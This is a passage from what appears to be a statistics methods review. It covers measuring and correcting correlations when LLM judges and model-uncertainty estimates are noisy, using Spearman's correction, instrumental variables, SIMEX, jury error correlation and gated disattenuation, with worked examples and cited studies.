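*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of methods for detecting made-up answers, avoids this overlap by estimating uncertainty from ten samples at temperature 1.0 and measuring correctness on a separate answer at temperature 0.1. This design can't be used with token probabilities, because they describe one particular answer.

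Style is harder to deal with than length because it has no simple measure. Santilli and colleagues point out that an answer with rare words may have low token probabilities and also share fewer words with the reference. They suggest that vocabulary and writing style could also affect both a model's stated confidence and an LLM judge's verdict. If so, the confidence and the verdict would correlate more strongly with each other than either does with human ratings.

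### What averaging several raters removes

Researchers often try to cancel a rater's errors by combining several raters or several runs. If K raters make errors of equal variance that correlate at ρ, the error in their average has a variance of

(1 + (K − 1)ρ) ÷ K

times that of one rater. Five raters with independent errors cut the variance by 80%. As K grows, the variance approaches ρ, which is the part of the error that the raters share.

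Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, estimated ρ, the correlation between errors, for juries made up of repeated runs of one model. The jurors chose the better answer in each of the 419 pairs in LLMBar, which its creators designed to mislead raters. A choice counted as an error if it disagreed with the reference verdict. The correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for Alibaba's Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax's models. Using five runs instead of one would therefore cut the error variance by only 2% to 4% for Qwen3 and by 24% to 27% for MiniMax. Most of the errors were mistakes that the model made on nearly every run.

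Larger juries were hardly more accurate. The smallest Qwen3 model got 46.3% of the pairs right with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This example is weaker evidence of correlated errors than it looks, because a majority vote lowers accuracy when jurors are independent and each is right less than half the time. Five such jurors would have scored about 43%. The results across all the single-model juries are stronger evidence. Predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9 on a second dataset, PandaLM, whereas predictions that included the correlation were off by less than 1.

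Combining different models helps more, but Yang and colleagues found that mixed juries also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. Two other studies measured this shortfall. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared panels on 400 pairs of answers. The last column of the table gives K ÷ (1 + (K − 1)ρ), the number of independent raters whose average would have the same error variance.

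| Panel | Raters | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
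| Hossain and colleagues: those six and the five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

In Kohli's data, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap could arise because certain items are hard for everyone, but differences in how much people disagreed about the items explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy (72%) and the accuracy independent raters would have reached (about 94%).

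The most capable raters made fewer errors, but their errors were more correlated. In Hossain and colleagues' data, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's own Gemini models. The average was 0.07 between a leading model and a small one. A panel that mixes leading and small models therefore has more independent errors, though it isn't necessarily more accurate. The mixed panel's majority vote was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

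An error that all the raters share distorts a correlation most when the uncertainty estimator shares it too. In the earlier example with a 30% length effect, suppose the random 20% differs between raters but the length effect is the same for all of them. Averaging five raters would then raise the spurious correlation from 0.30 to 0.33.

Entering each rater's score as a separate row of data also makes the sample look larger than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 answer pairs from one part of a benchmark and tested whether ten raters preferred the reference answers. The result was significant in 79% of the draws when every vote was counted as an independent observation, but in only 52% when each pair was counted once.

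### Designs that reduce shared error

A researcher can prevent some kinds of shared error by keeping the two measurements apart, and can adjust for others after measuring their cause.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Different models for the rater and the estimator | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes that most models make, and common responses to length or style |
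| Separate runs and samples for each score | Accidents of a single output | Anything that recurs on every run |
| Disjoint questions for each score | Luck in which questions a model receives | A model's habits on all questions |
| Adjustment for measured confounders | The effect of each property, if the measurement is accurate | Properties that nobody measured |

A researcher can also test for shared sampling error by drawing two separate sets of samples for each question and computing both scores from each set. The correlation between the two scores within a set includes any error they share through the samples, but the correlation between one set's tone score and the other set's certainty score doesn't. In the case with no true relation and an error correlation of 0.5, the first correlation would be 0.20 and the second about 0. If the two correlations are equal, the scores don't share sampling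 error, but they may still share a stable bias, such as a response to length.

Researchers can measure decisiveness and certainty on separate questions only when the unit of analysis is larger than a single question. In a comparison of 20 models on 1,000 questions, they could average decisiveness over a random 500 and certainty over the other 500. If the first 500 happen to suit a particular model, that no longer raises both of its averages. However, each average is less reliable because it depends on fewer questions. Splitting the questions also doesn't remove any shared error caused by answer length, since a model that writes long answers to everything will do so in both halves.

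Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend taking correctness labels from tasks with an exact check, such as running a program against a set of tests. Such a check replaces the rater, but nothing comparable exists for how confident an answer sounds.

When a confounder such as length remains, the researcher can calculate a partial correlation, which is the correlation between the parts of the two scores that a straight-line relation with the confounder doesn't explain:

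partial correlation = (r − a × b) ÷ √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Here r is the correlation between the two scores, and a and b are their correlations with the confounder. In the example with a 30% length effect, a and b are both √0.3, or 0.55, so a × b is 0.30 and the partial correlation is 0. The adjustment works because a program can count words exactly. If the shared influence were instead a feature of style that another rater scored with a reliability of 0.5, a and b would shrink to 0.39 and the partial correlation would be 0.18. This spurious correlation could be mistaken for a real one because it remains after controlling for style.

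Adjusting for length can also remove part of a real association. "I think it might be Canberra" is twice as long as "It is Canberra" because of the hedging, so length partly reflects the tone being measured. A researcher can limit this loss by counting only the words that don't express doubt.

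## How can an observed correlation be corrected?

Spearman's correction for attenuation runs the attenuation formula backwards:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The arithmetic is easy. Most mistakes come from plugging in a reliability that belongs to different answers, a different kind of repetition or a different number of runs. To avoid them, a researcher can work in this order:

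1. Fix the unit (an answer, a question or a model) and decide which replicates the claim allows, such as reruns of one prompt or rewordings of it.
2. Estimate each instrument's reliability on the units in the correlation, or on a random sample of them.
3. Convert each reliability to the number of replicates that the study averaged.
4. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities.
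5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on resampled units to get an interval.

In the study of 1,000 answers, the observed correlation is 0.30. Suppose one run of the rater has a reliability of 0.58 and an agreement rate from ten samples has a reliability of 0.83. The square root of their product is 0.69, and dividing 0.30 by 0.69 gives a corrected correlation of 0.43.

Step 3 is easy to get wrong. The average of five rater runs has a reliability of 0.87, and a researcher who used that figure for single-run scores would get a corrected correlation of 0.35, which is too low. Correlating five-run averages but using the single-run reliability would give 0.53, which is too high.

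If replicates differ in more than one way, each kind of error shrinks at its own rate. Del Giudice (2024), in *Disattenuation magic*, reproduces a formula by Vispoel, Morris and Kilinc for questionnaires with several items and several sittings. For a rater with W wordings of its prompt and K runs of each, the formula becomes

reliability = true variance ÷ (true variance + wording variance ÷ W + rerun variance ÷ (W × K))

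With the earlier variance shares of 0.58 for true scores, 0.30 for wording and 0.12 for reruns, running three wordings twice each gives a reliability of 0.83. Running six wordings once each also takes six runs but gives 0.89.

### Checking the prediction

A corrected correlation is a prediction of the correlation that better measurement would give, and the researcher can test part of it with a few more runs. If a single run has a reliability of 0.58, averaging five runs should raise the observed correlation from 0.30 to about 0.37.

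The researcher has to estimate reliability from data other than those used to test the predicted rise in correlation. If the estimate came from the same five runs on the same answers, the rise would follow almost entirely from the arithmetic, so it would not test the prediction. In a fair test, the researcher estimates reliability on 200 answers and predicts the rise for the other 800. If the prediction is right, the rise should fall between about 0.03 and 0.11 in 95% of such tests, so finding no rise would clearly suggest that the prediction is wrong.

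A successful test supports only the rater's reliability figure of 0.58, because the estimator's reliability affects both correlations equally and cancels out. The test also would not detect a stable bias, such as a response to length.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

The usual interval for a corrected correlation is the interval for the observed correlation with both ends divided by the same square root. In the example this gives 0.35 to 0.51, but the calculation assumes the reliabilities are known. Allowing for uncertainty in the rater's reliability barely widens the interval if that reliability was estimated from five runs on each of 200 answers. With only 20 answers, the interval would run from roughly 0.32 to 0.54.

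Moss used simulated samples of 50 to 400 to test Hunter and Schmidt's method, the usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a corrected correlation. Its 95% intervals contained the true value only 82% of the time on average, and least often in samples below 200. Moss's alternative, which allows for error in the observed correlation and both reliabilities, usually gave intervals that were too wide. Moss also applied both methods to a correlation of 0.52 between emotional intelligence and agreeableness among 85 people. Both measures have a reliability of 0.79, so the corrected correlation is 0.66. The usual method gives an interval of 0.46 to 0.86, and Moss's gives 0.33 to 0.90.

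A bootstrap is a simple way to include all the uncertainty. The researcher draws 1,000 answers at random with replacement, keeps every replicate of each answer together, and recalculates the observed correlation, both reliabilities and the corrected value. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the corrected values form the interval. If the data contain several answers to each question, the researcher should draw whole questions, because answers to the same question aren't independent. Some draws may give impossible values above 1, a problem covered in the next section.

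### What the corrected value refers to

The corrected correlation of 0.43 is an estimate of the correlation between two sets of true scores. If the reliabilities came from repeated runs, the true scores are the long-run averages for this rater, with this prompt, and for this estimator. The result isn't an estimate of the correlation between how decisive the answers actually sound and how certain the model was.

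The remaining gap can be large. Suppose the rater's long-run scores correlate at 0.8 with real decisiveness, and the estimator's at 0.7 with real certainty. If the other influences on the two sets of scores are unrelated, the real correlation is 0.43 ÷ (0.8 × 0.7), or 0.77. But if length affects both, the real correlation could be 0, and reruns can't distinguish these cases.

Human ratings can close part of the gap. Suppose people rate the decisiveness of 200 randomly chosen answers without seeing the automated scores. The researcher could simply correlate those ratings with the certainty estimates, but with 200 answers a correlation of 0.30 has an interval from 0.17 to 0.42. The other 800 answers can help too, because

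covariance of human ratings with certainty = covariance of automated ratings with certainty + covariance of (human − automated) with certainty

The researcher estimates the first term on the right from the large set and the second from the 200 answers. In the earlier example, length produced the whole correlation of 0.30. If the human ratings are unaffected by length, the second term would be −0.30 and the total would be 0.

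The automated scores help more when they correlate strongly with the human ratings. If that correlation is 0.7 and the link with certainty is weak, the best weighting of the automated scores gives about as much precision as 330 human ratings alone. The researcher converts the covariance into a correlation by dividing it by the standard deviations of the human ratings and the certainty estimates, then corrects for random error in both. This correction requires a second human rating of at least some answers.

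This method assumes that the choice of answers for human rating is unrelated to any of the scores. Choosing the 200 hardest cases, or those on which two raters disagreed, would violate this assumption. The method also treats human ratings as the standard, so if human raters mistake length for confidence, the correction keeps that bias. It corrects for error only in the automated ratings, not in the uncertainty estimates, because people can judge how confident an answer sounds but can't supply a gold label for a model's internal certainty. Taking a hundred samples per question would make the agreement rate between samples more precise, but that rate still wouldn't directly measure the model's certainty.

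Human labels are more directly useful for correcting an AUROC, where the possible errors are in labeling each answer right or wrong. The researcher can use the 200 human-labeled answers to estimate PPV and NPV, the shares of automated "right" and "wrong" labels that are correct, and then invert the earlier formula. In the earlier example, this corrects the observed 0.71 to 0.5 + 0.21 ÷ 0.7 = 0.80. This correction still assumes that the label errors are unrelated to the uncertainty scores.

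### Spearman's cross-correlations

Spearman's own recipe didn't start from a published reliability. The page of the 1904 paper that Del Giudice reproduces instructs the investigator to make at least two independent series of observations of each variable. With rater runs D1 and D2 and certainty estimates C1 and C2 from separate samples, the corrected correlation is

average of r(D1,C1), r(D1,C2), r(D2,C1) and r(D2,C2) ÷ √(r(D1,D2) × r(C1,C2))

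If the four cross-correlations average 0.30, the two runs correlate at 0.58, and the two certainty estimates correlate at 0.83, the corrected correlation is again 0.43. If one series is much more accurate than its partner, as might happen when D1 and D2 come from different rater models, Spearman recommends using the geometric mean of the cross-correlations in the numerator. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the ordinary average would make the corrected correlation about 2% too high.

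This design suits a researcher who can run both instruments twice in full, and it can also remove some shared error. If each set of samples supplies both a tone score and a certainty score for a question, the researcher can drop the two matched pairs from the numerator and keep r(D1,C2) and r(D2,C1), whose tone and certainty scores come from different samples. In the earlier example with no true relation and an error correlation of 0.5, the matched pairs alone give a corrected correlation of 0.33, all four pairs give 0.17, and the crossed pairs give the correct value, 0.

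### Instrumental variables

Economists often use a second measurement as an instrumental variable, meaning a variable that is related to the true predictor but not to the error in its measurement. If C1 is the predictor and C2 the instrument, the estimated slope is

covariance of C2 with decisiveness ÷ covariance of C2 with C1

In the earlier regression example, error reduced the slope from 8 to 4.8. The covariance with decisiveness was 0.24, and the covariance of C2 with C1 equals the true variance of certainty, 0.03. The corrected estimate is therefore 0.24 ÷ 0.03 = 8, the true slope. Using two rater runs in the same way recovers the reverse slope of 0.08. The true correlation is the square root of the product of the two slopes, √(8 × 0.08) = 0.8.

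With only two variables, using an instrumental variable is equivalent to Spearman's correction. Instrumental variables are more useful in a regression with controls, where measurement error shrinks the slope more. A control such as length can explain part of the true variation in certainty but none of the random error. If length explains half of the true variance of 0.03 in the example, 0.015 remains alongside an error variance of 0.02, and the slope is multiplied by 0.015 ÷ 0.035, or 0.43, instead of 0.6.

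Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed this approach for experiments that measure people's behavior more than once. They replicated three classic experiments using repeated surveys of Caltech students, whose payments depended on their answers. The results changed substantially when the analysis allowed for measurement error. They also warn that noisy controls can lead researchers to identify "new" phenomena. For example, decisiveness might seem to predict wrong answers even after a study controls for certainty, only because the certainty estimate is too noisy to control for certainty fully.

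The instrument's errors must be unrelated to the rater's errors and to those in the other certainty estimate. Using separate samples doesn't ensure this if length biases all of them. Using a different kind of estimator as the instrument might avoid that bias but introduce another. For instance, stated confidence would be a poor choice if the model's wording habits affect both the number it states and its tone. When the assumptions hold, the usual intervals should be trouble-free as long as reliability is reasonably high, according to *One Instrument to Rule Them All* (2021).

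### Standardised scores and split indicators

Standardising noisy scores before using an instrumental variable makes the correction too large, because their standard deviation already includes the measurement error. Jerzak and Jessee (2026) show in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* that the ordinary regression slope then shrinks only by a factor of the square root of the reliability, while the instrumental-variable method still divides by the full reliability. In the example, decisiveness should rise by 1.39 points for each standard deviation of true certainty, but the ordinary regression gives 1.07 and the instrumental-variable method gives 1.79.

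One solution is to split the indicators behind a score, such as the questions in a quiz, into two halves and score each half separately. Researchers then divide each half's slope by the square root of the correlation between the halves and average the two results. They repeat this for all possible splits, take the median, and bootstrap the whole procedure.

Jerzak and Jessee tested several methods on 3,059 respondents to a 2024 American election survey. The predictor was a four-question quiz on political knowledge, and the outcome was how strongly people saw voting as a duty, on a seven-point scale. The table gives the slope for one standard deviation of knowledge, with knowledge scored in two ways.

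| Method | Number of correct answers | Item response model |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.419 | 0.420 |
| Instrumental variable, not adjusted for standardising | 1.143 | 1.139 |
| Split-indicator correction | 0.620 | 0.624 |
| Joint latent-variable model | – | 0.668 |
| Method of composition | – | 0.200 |

The ratio of 0.620 to 1.143 implies that two-question halves of the quiz correlated at only about 0.29. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the full quiz a reliability of about 0.45, and dividing 0.419 by √0.45 also gives about 0.62.

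The split-indicator correction is useful for semantic entropy because it doesn't rely on the Spearman–Brown formula, which is only approximate there. The researcher correlates five-sample entropy with decisiveness and divides the result by the square root of the correlation between the two five-sample entropies. Correcting a correlation rather than a slope also requires dividing by the square root of the rater's reliability. The method is riskier for a rater's checklist. Both halves of a checklist come from one reading of the answer, so mistakes that cluster in particular answers will make the halves agree too well. If the items cover different aspects of quality, the halves may instead agree too little, and Jerzak and Jessee suggest considering repeated tests in such cases.

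### Latent-variable models

A latent-variable model estimates the measurement errors and the correlation together. It treats each answer's true decisiveness and true certainty as unknowns, describes how every observed score depends on them, and estimates the correlation between the two unknowns. Jerzak and Jessee consider joint estimation the gold standard where it is feasible, and their own correction came close to it.

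If the only data are two runs of each instrument, such a model will give much the same result as Spearman's formula. It is more useful when the data are uneven, for example if some answers have five ratings and others have one. It can also include separate terms for prompt wordings and answer length, and treat a three-point rating as three ordered categories. But the researcher has to specify how each score arises, which is difficult for a hidden-state probe, and a wrong specification can bias the result.

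The method of composition, in the last row of the table, weakens the slope further, although it looks similar. It draws plausible true scores from a measurement model that leaves out the outcome, runs the regression on each draw, and averages the results. Each draw adds new noise to the predictor, so the slope fell to 0.200, less than half the uncorrected value. A researcher who simulates possible rater scores to account for uncertainty would make the same mistake.

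### Adding noise and extrapolating back

Simulation extrapolation (SIMEX) estimates the effect of measurement error by adding more error. The researcher adds random noise to the scores, recalculates the correlation many times at each noise level, fits a curve to the averages, and extends the curve back to the point of no error (Stefanski and Cook, 1993, *Simulation-Extrapolation*).

In the worked example, the rater's errors account for 42% of the variance in its scores. The table shows how the correlation falls from 0.30 as a computer adds more error of the same kind.

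| Added error, as a multiple of the rater's own | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 |
| 0.5 | 0.273 |
| 1 | 0.252 |
| 1.5 | 0.235 |
| 2 | 0.221 |

Removing the original error corresponds to a multiple of −1. A quadratic curve through these points gives 0.365 at −1, lower than the 0.394 obtained by dividing by √0.58. Stefanski and Cook note that quadratic curves tend to undercorrect like this because the true curve bends more sharply as the error approaches zero.

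SIMEX is therefore a poor substitute for Spearman's formula when the formula applies. It is more useful for results with no simple correction formula, such as a rank correlation in skewed data or a regression with several noisy predictors. Carroll, Ruppert and colleagues, in *Simulation Extrapolation*, recommend it for any error process that a computer can simulate, which could include flipping right and wrong labels at a known rate. The researcher still has to know how large the errors are, and the standard version assumes that they follow a bell curve. *Nonparametric simulation extrapolation for measurement error models* (2021) removes the bell-curve assumption.

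*What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026) used SIMEX to test whether rater noise could explain a null result. The paper examined which characteristics of 16,940 responses from 343 research interviews predicted that a response would contribute to the interview study's findings. GPT-5.4 rated that contribution from 1 to 5 and seven of the ten characteristics from 1 to 3. Clarity and surprisal (how unpredictable a response's words are on average) didn't predict contribution, although developers of interview systems often use both to measure quality.

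The researchers added noise to the automated ratings based on the ratings' Krippendorff's alphas and used 500 bootstrap samples to estimate standard errors. The table compares the coefficients for eight characteristics, with "n.s." in place of coefficients that weren't statistically significant.

| Characteristic | Original | After SIMEX |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a research question | 0.922 | 1.320 |
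| Personal meaning to the participant | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Specificity | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Spontaneity | 0.093 | 0.002 (n.s.) |
| Relevance to the interviewer's question | 0.081 | 0.040 (n.s.) |
| Understandable out of context | 0.030 | −0.013 (n.s.) |
| Surprisal | 0.013 (n.s.) | 0.017 (n.s.) |
| Clarity | 0.002 (n.s.) | 0.011 (n.s.) |

Several coefficients shrank after the correction, even though measurement error usually weakens associations. Relevance was measured noisily, so some of its effect probably showed up in the original regression's coefficients for spontaneity and other characteristics. Correcting for error in one predictor can therefore remove the apparent effect of another.

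The correction for clarity may be too small. The alphas measure agreement between GPT-5.4 and people, which isn't the same as the rater's reliability. They also come from 100 excerpts that the researchers balanced so that each rating was about equally common. Judging by the raw and standardised coefficients, clarity varied much less than relevance in the full dataset (its standard deviation was about 58% as large). Its reliability there was therefore probably lower than its alpha of 0.61.

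Even so, noise is unlikely to explain why no large effect was found. The original 95% interval for clarity had an upper limit of 0.036. If the clarity ratings had a reliability of only 0.3, correcting for it would raise that limit to roughly 0.12, still far below the uncorrected coefficient for relevance. Surprisal was computed by a program, so its scores contain no rater error.

### Corrections for averages

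Much recent work on correcting automated raters deals with average scores that may be too high or too low, rather than with weakened correlations. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) distinguishes methods that model the rater's error rates, such as the Rogan–Gladen correction, from those that don't, such as prediction-powered inference.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a rater that accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, the rater will mark 60% of its answers right. The Rogan–Gladen formula is

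corrected accuracy = (share marked right + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the 90% and specificity the 70%. It gives (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6, or 50%. Prediction-powered inference instead measures how far the rater's average differs from the human average on a labelled subset, here 10 points, and subtracts that from the 60%.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples if the labelled subset is random. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because it still works when the share of right answers in the subset differs from the share in the full set, as long as the error rates are the same in both. For example, if 80% of the labelled answers were right, prediction-powered inference would estimate the accuracy above as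 62%.

Used this way, neither method corrects a correlation across answers, because both change only the average and leave the individual scores as noisy as before. (The covariance method for human ratings applies the idea behind prediction-powered inference to products of scores instead of the scores themselves.) The Rogan–Gladen correction also can't correct a correlation across models if they all share the same error rates, because it then stretches and shifts every model's accuracy by the same amounts, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

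Estimating the error rates separately for each model can even weaken the observed correlation. Suppose 20 models have true accuracies around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each answers its own 1,000 questions. With the rater above, the uncorrected accuracies have a reliability of about 0.79. If the researcher corrects each model using 100 of its answers that humans labelled right and 100 that they labelled wrong, errors in the estimated rates reduce the reliability to about 0.48. A true correlation of 0.6 with an error-free measure would then appear as 0.41 instead of 0.53. Separate corrections are worthwhile only if the rater's true error rates differ enough between models to outweigh this loss.

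## When does the correction give a wrong or impossible answer?

Spearman's correction divides by estimated reliabilities. If the true reliabilities are low and the sample is small, an estimate can fall near zero, and the corrected correlation can then be far above 1.

Suppose both instruments have the same reliability, so the correction divides the observed correlation by that reliability. Suppose also that the reliability is underestimated by 0.10. With an observed correlation of 0.30, estimating the reliability at 0.50 instead of 0.60 raises the corrected value from 0.50 to 0.60. With an observed correlation of 0.10, estimating it at 0.02 instead of 0.12 raises the corrected value from 0.83 to 5, which is above the maximum possible correlation of 1.

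Errors of that size are common in small studies. Moss (2026), in *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations*, uses a standard error for Cronbach's alpha that also works for the average of K runs on n answers, if the errors follow a bell curve and are equally large in every run:

standard error = (1 − reliability) × √(2K ÷ (n(K − 1)))

For two runs on each of 50 answers and a reliability of 0.30, the standard error is 0.20. About one such study in ten would estimate the reliability at zero or below. (A negative estimate means that the averages for different answers vary less than rerun noise alone should make them vary.)

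The same problem occurs in psychology experiments on how well people ignore distractions. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) simulated such experiments with realistic noise and a true correlation of 0.80. The corrected correlations ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, and 10% were above 1. Hierarchical models, which estimate the noise and the correlation together, also gave imprecise estimates, but their wide intervals made the imprecision visible.

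### A correlation of 24,000

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) found more extreme values in data from image classifiers. They used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images with 100 classes and 500 training images per class. They compared two scores of how difficult each image is for a neural network to learn. EL2N measures the size of the network's error on the image early in training, and dynamic uncertainty measures how much the network's probability for the correct class fluctuates during training. Both scores change when researchers retrain the network with a different random seed.

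Within each class, Li and Ni averaged each score over two seeds and correlated the averages. They estimated the reliabilities from the same two seeds. Spearman's correction gave a value above 1 or below −1 in 70 of the 100 classes, and the largest was 24,000.

The figure of 24,000 is arbitrary. Some estimated reliabilities were negative, down to −0.06, so the program replaced any product of reliabilities below one billionth with one billionth. Dividing an observed correlation of 0.76 by the square root of one billionth gives 24,000. A lower minimum would have given a larger number.

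Reliabilities near zero can't explain most of the 70 impossible values, because both reliabilities passed a lenient significance test in 97 of the classes. Two other faults probably contributed. Scores from the same seed share errors, which raises the observed correlation. The reliability estimate, like ICC(2,1), is also too low if a seed makes a whole class easier or harder. Li and Ni present these values to illustrate how the correction fails, not to estimate the true correlations.

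### Why separate seeds don't solve the problem

One possible remedy is to compute the observed correlation from some seeds and the reliabilities from others. This removes the shared errors, but Li and Ni prove that the mean squared error of the corrected value is still infinite, even if we count only the cases where both reliability estimates are positive. The proof has four steps:

1. The square of the corrected correlation is the squared observed correlation divided by both reliability estimates. Neither estimate can be above 1, so the result is at least as large as it would be after dividing by the first estimate alone.
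2. The observed correlation and the reliabilities come from separate seeds. For any given set of true scores, the average of that ratio is therefore the average squared correlation times the average of 1 ÷ estimate.
3. Near zero, the chance that the estimate falls in a narrow band is at least proportional to the width of the band. The band from 0.025 to 0.05 is half as wide as the band from 0.05 to 0.10, but 1 ÷ estimate is twice as large there. Each band therefore adds at least the same fixed amount to the average.
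4. There is no end to such bands as the estimate approaches zero, so the average of 1 ÷ estimate is infinite.

The true correlation is between −1 and 1, so if the corrected correlation has an infinite average square, its mean squared error is also infinite. The proof doesn't require the scores or errors to follow a bell curve.

The infinite average has no practical effect in a large study. It comes from reliability estimates near zero. With 1,000 units, two replicates each and a reliability of 0.5, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.024, so zero is about 20 standard deviations away and such estimates will never occur in practice. With 50 units and a low reliability, estimates near zero are common.

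### Correcting only when both reliabilities are clearly above zero

Li and Ni propose a rule called gated disattenuation. It uses two terms from the ICC formula, W for the variation within units and B for the variation between units.

1. For each instrument, compare B ÷ W with the value that it would exceed only 10% of the time if the reliability were zero.
2. If either instrument fails this test, report the observed correlation and state that it is uncorrected.
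3. If both pass, calculate an upper confidence bound for each reliability, which should be at or above the true reliability 90% of the time.
4. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two bounds, and cut off the result at 1 or −1.

With 50 answers and three runs each, an instrument passes the test if the estimated reliability of its three-run average is above 0.26. Suppose both instruments have an estimated reliability of 0.40 and the observed correlation is 0.20. The usual correction gives 0.50. The gated rule replaces each estimate with its upper bound, 0.57, and gives 0.35. In this design, the gated rule can multiply a correlation by at most 2.12. With 500 answers the limit is 5.55, because instruments with lower reliability can pass the test.

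Each row of the table shows mean squared errors from 2,000 simulated studies with three replicates per unit. The reliabilities are for the averages of the three replicates.

| Units | Reliabilities | True correlation | No correction | Usual correction, cut off at 1 | Gated rule | Left uncorrected by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 94% |
| 50 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 87% |
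| 100 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 75% |
| 500 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.3 and 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 42% |
| 50 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 86% |

With 500 units, the rule cuts the squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. The typical error in the correlation falls from 0.32 to 0.22, which is still large when the true correlation is 0.4.

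With 100 units or fewer, the rule avoids extreme estimates mainly because it rarely changes the observed correlation. In the second row, the uncorrected correlation averages about 0.08, which is a poor estimate of the true value of 0.4.

The rule also hardly helps when the true correlation is 0.8. Another method, which uses simulation to choose a minimum value for the reliabilities, reduced the error in that case to 0.29. But when the true correlation was zero, that method's error was 0.19, compared with 0.02 without correction. A researcher doesn't know the true correlation in advance, so can't tell which method will have the smaller error.

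The significance test matters most in small samples. In a separate simulation with 20 units and reliabilities of 0.1, dropping the test raised the error from 0.185 to 0.471. With 500 units and reliabilities of 0.2, dropping it lowered the error from 0.046 to 0.040, whereas replacing the upper bounds with the ordinary estimates raised the error to 0.063.

#### What the guarantees assume

The limit on the multiplier holds for any data. The 90% coverage of the upper bounds requires normally distributed true scores and errors, with the same error variance and number of replicates for every unit. Under those assumptions, at least 80% of the time, the corrected correlation will be no further from zero than it would be if corrected with the true reliabilities. An uncorrected correlation always meets that standard, so the guarantee only protects against overcorrection. It doesn't provide an interval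 for the true correlation.

In simulations where the error variance rose steeply with the score, the bounds covered the true reliability only 79% to 84% of the time. Li and Ni therefore compute the rank correlation between each unit's average and the variance of its replicates. If this correlation is above 0.5 or below −0.5, they also calculate a bootstrap bound and use the larger of the two bounds.

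This check could miss the problem in agreement rates among repeated samples. Their sampling error is smallest when the true rate is near 0 or 1 and largest when it is 0.5. Because the error rises and then falls as the rate increases, the rank correlation is about zero if the rates are spread evenly, even though the error variance differs greatly between questions.

#### The full set of images

Li and Ni also analyzed all 50,000 training images together. They took EL2N from one training run, dynamic uncertainty from another, and the reliabilities from two more. The gated rule corrected the observed correlation of 0.64 to 0.88. Across the 12 ways to assign four runs to these roles, the usual correction gave values between 0.89 and 0.98.

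Taking both scores from the same runs gave 0.94 under the gated rule, but errors in the two scores from one run correlate at 0.28, which can inflate that figure. Sampling error across images is tiny because there are so many of them, but the 0.88 result still assumes that errors are independent between runs, and the true correlation is not known for comparison.

### What a value above 1 means

Sampling error alone can produce a corrected correlation above 1. If two instruments measure exactly the same thing, their true correlation is 1, and about half of all studies will give a corrected value above 1. Shared errors, a reliability estimate that is too low, or a reliability for the wrong number of runs can also cause this.

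Moss gives an example in which 488 sixth-graders completed two questionnaires about self-concept. The scores correlated at 0.57 and the reliabilities were 0.56 and 0.55, so the corrected correlation is 1.03. Moss's 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 1, so the questionnaires could measure the same trait or two similar ones.

To get this interval, Moss draws a confidence curve. For each possible true correlation from −1 to 1, a program finds the observed correlation and reliabilities that are closest to the data while being consistent with that true correlation, then calculates a p-value for the remaining mismatch. The curve plots 1 minus the p-value. Its lowest point is the best estimate, and the 95% interval contains the correlations where the curve is below 0.95.

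Moss recommends showing the whole curve because the interval alone can be uninformative. If the reliabilities are very uncertain, the interval may run from −1 to 1. It can also be empty, meaning no possible correlation fits the data at that level. A researcher might then try other levels until the interval is no longer empty, whereas the curve shows how poorly even the best value fits.

Moss's 2026 method is simpler and needs only figures that papers usually publish. Writing r for the observed correlation, Rx and Ry for the reliabilities and SE for a standard error, its formula is equivalent to

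SE of corrected value = corrected value × √((SE of r ÷ r)² + ¼(SE of Rx ÷ Rx)² + ¼(SE of Ry ÷ Ry)²)

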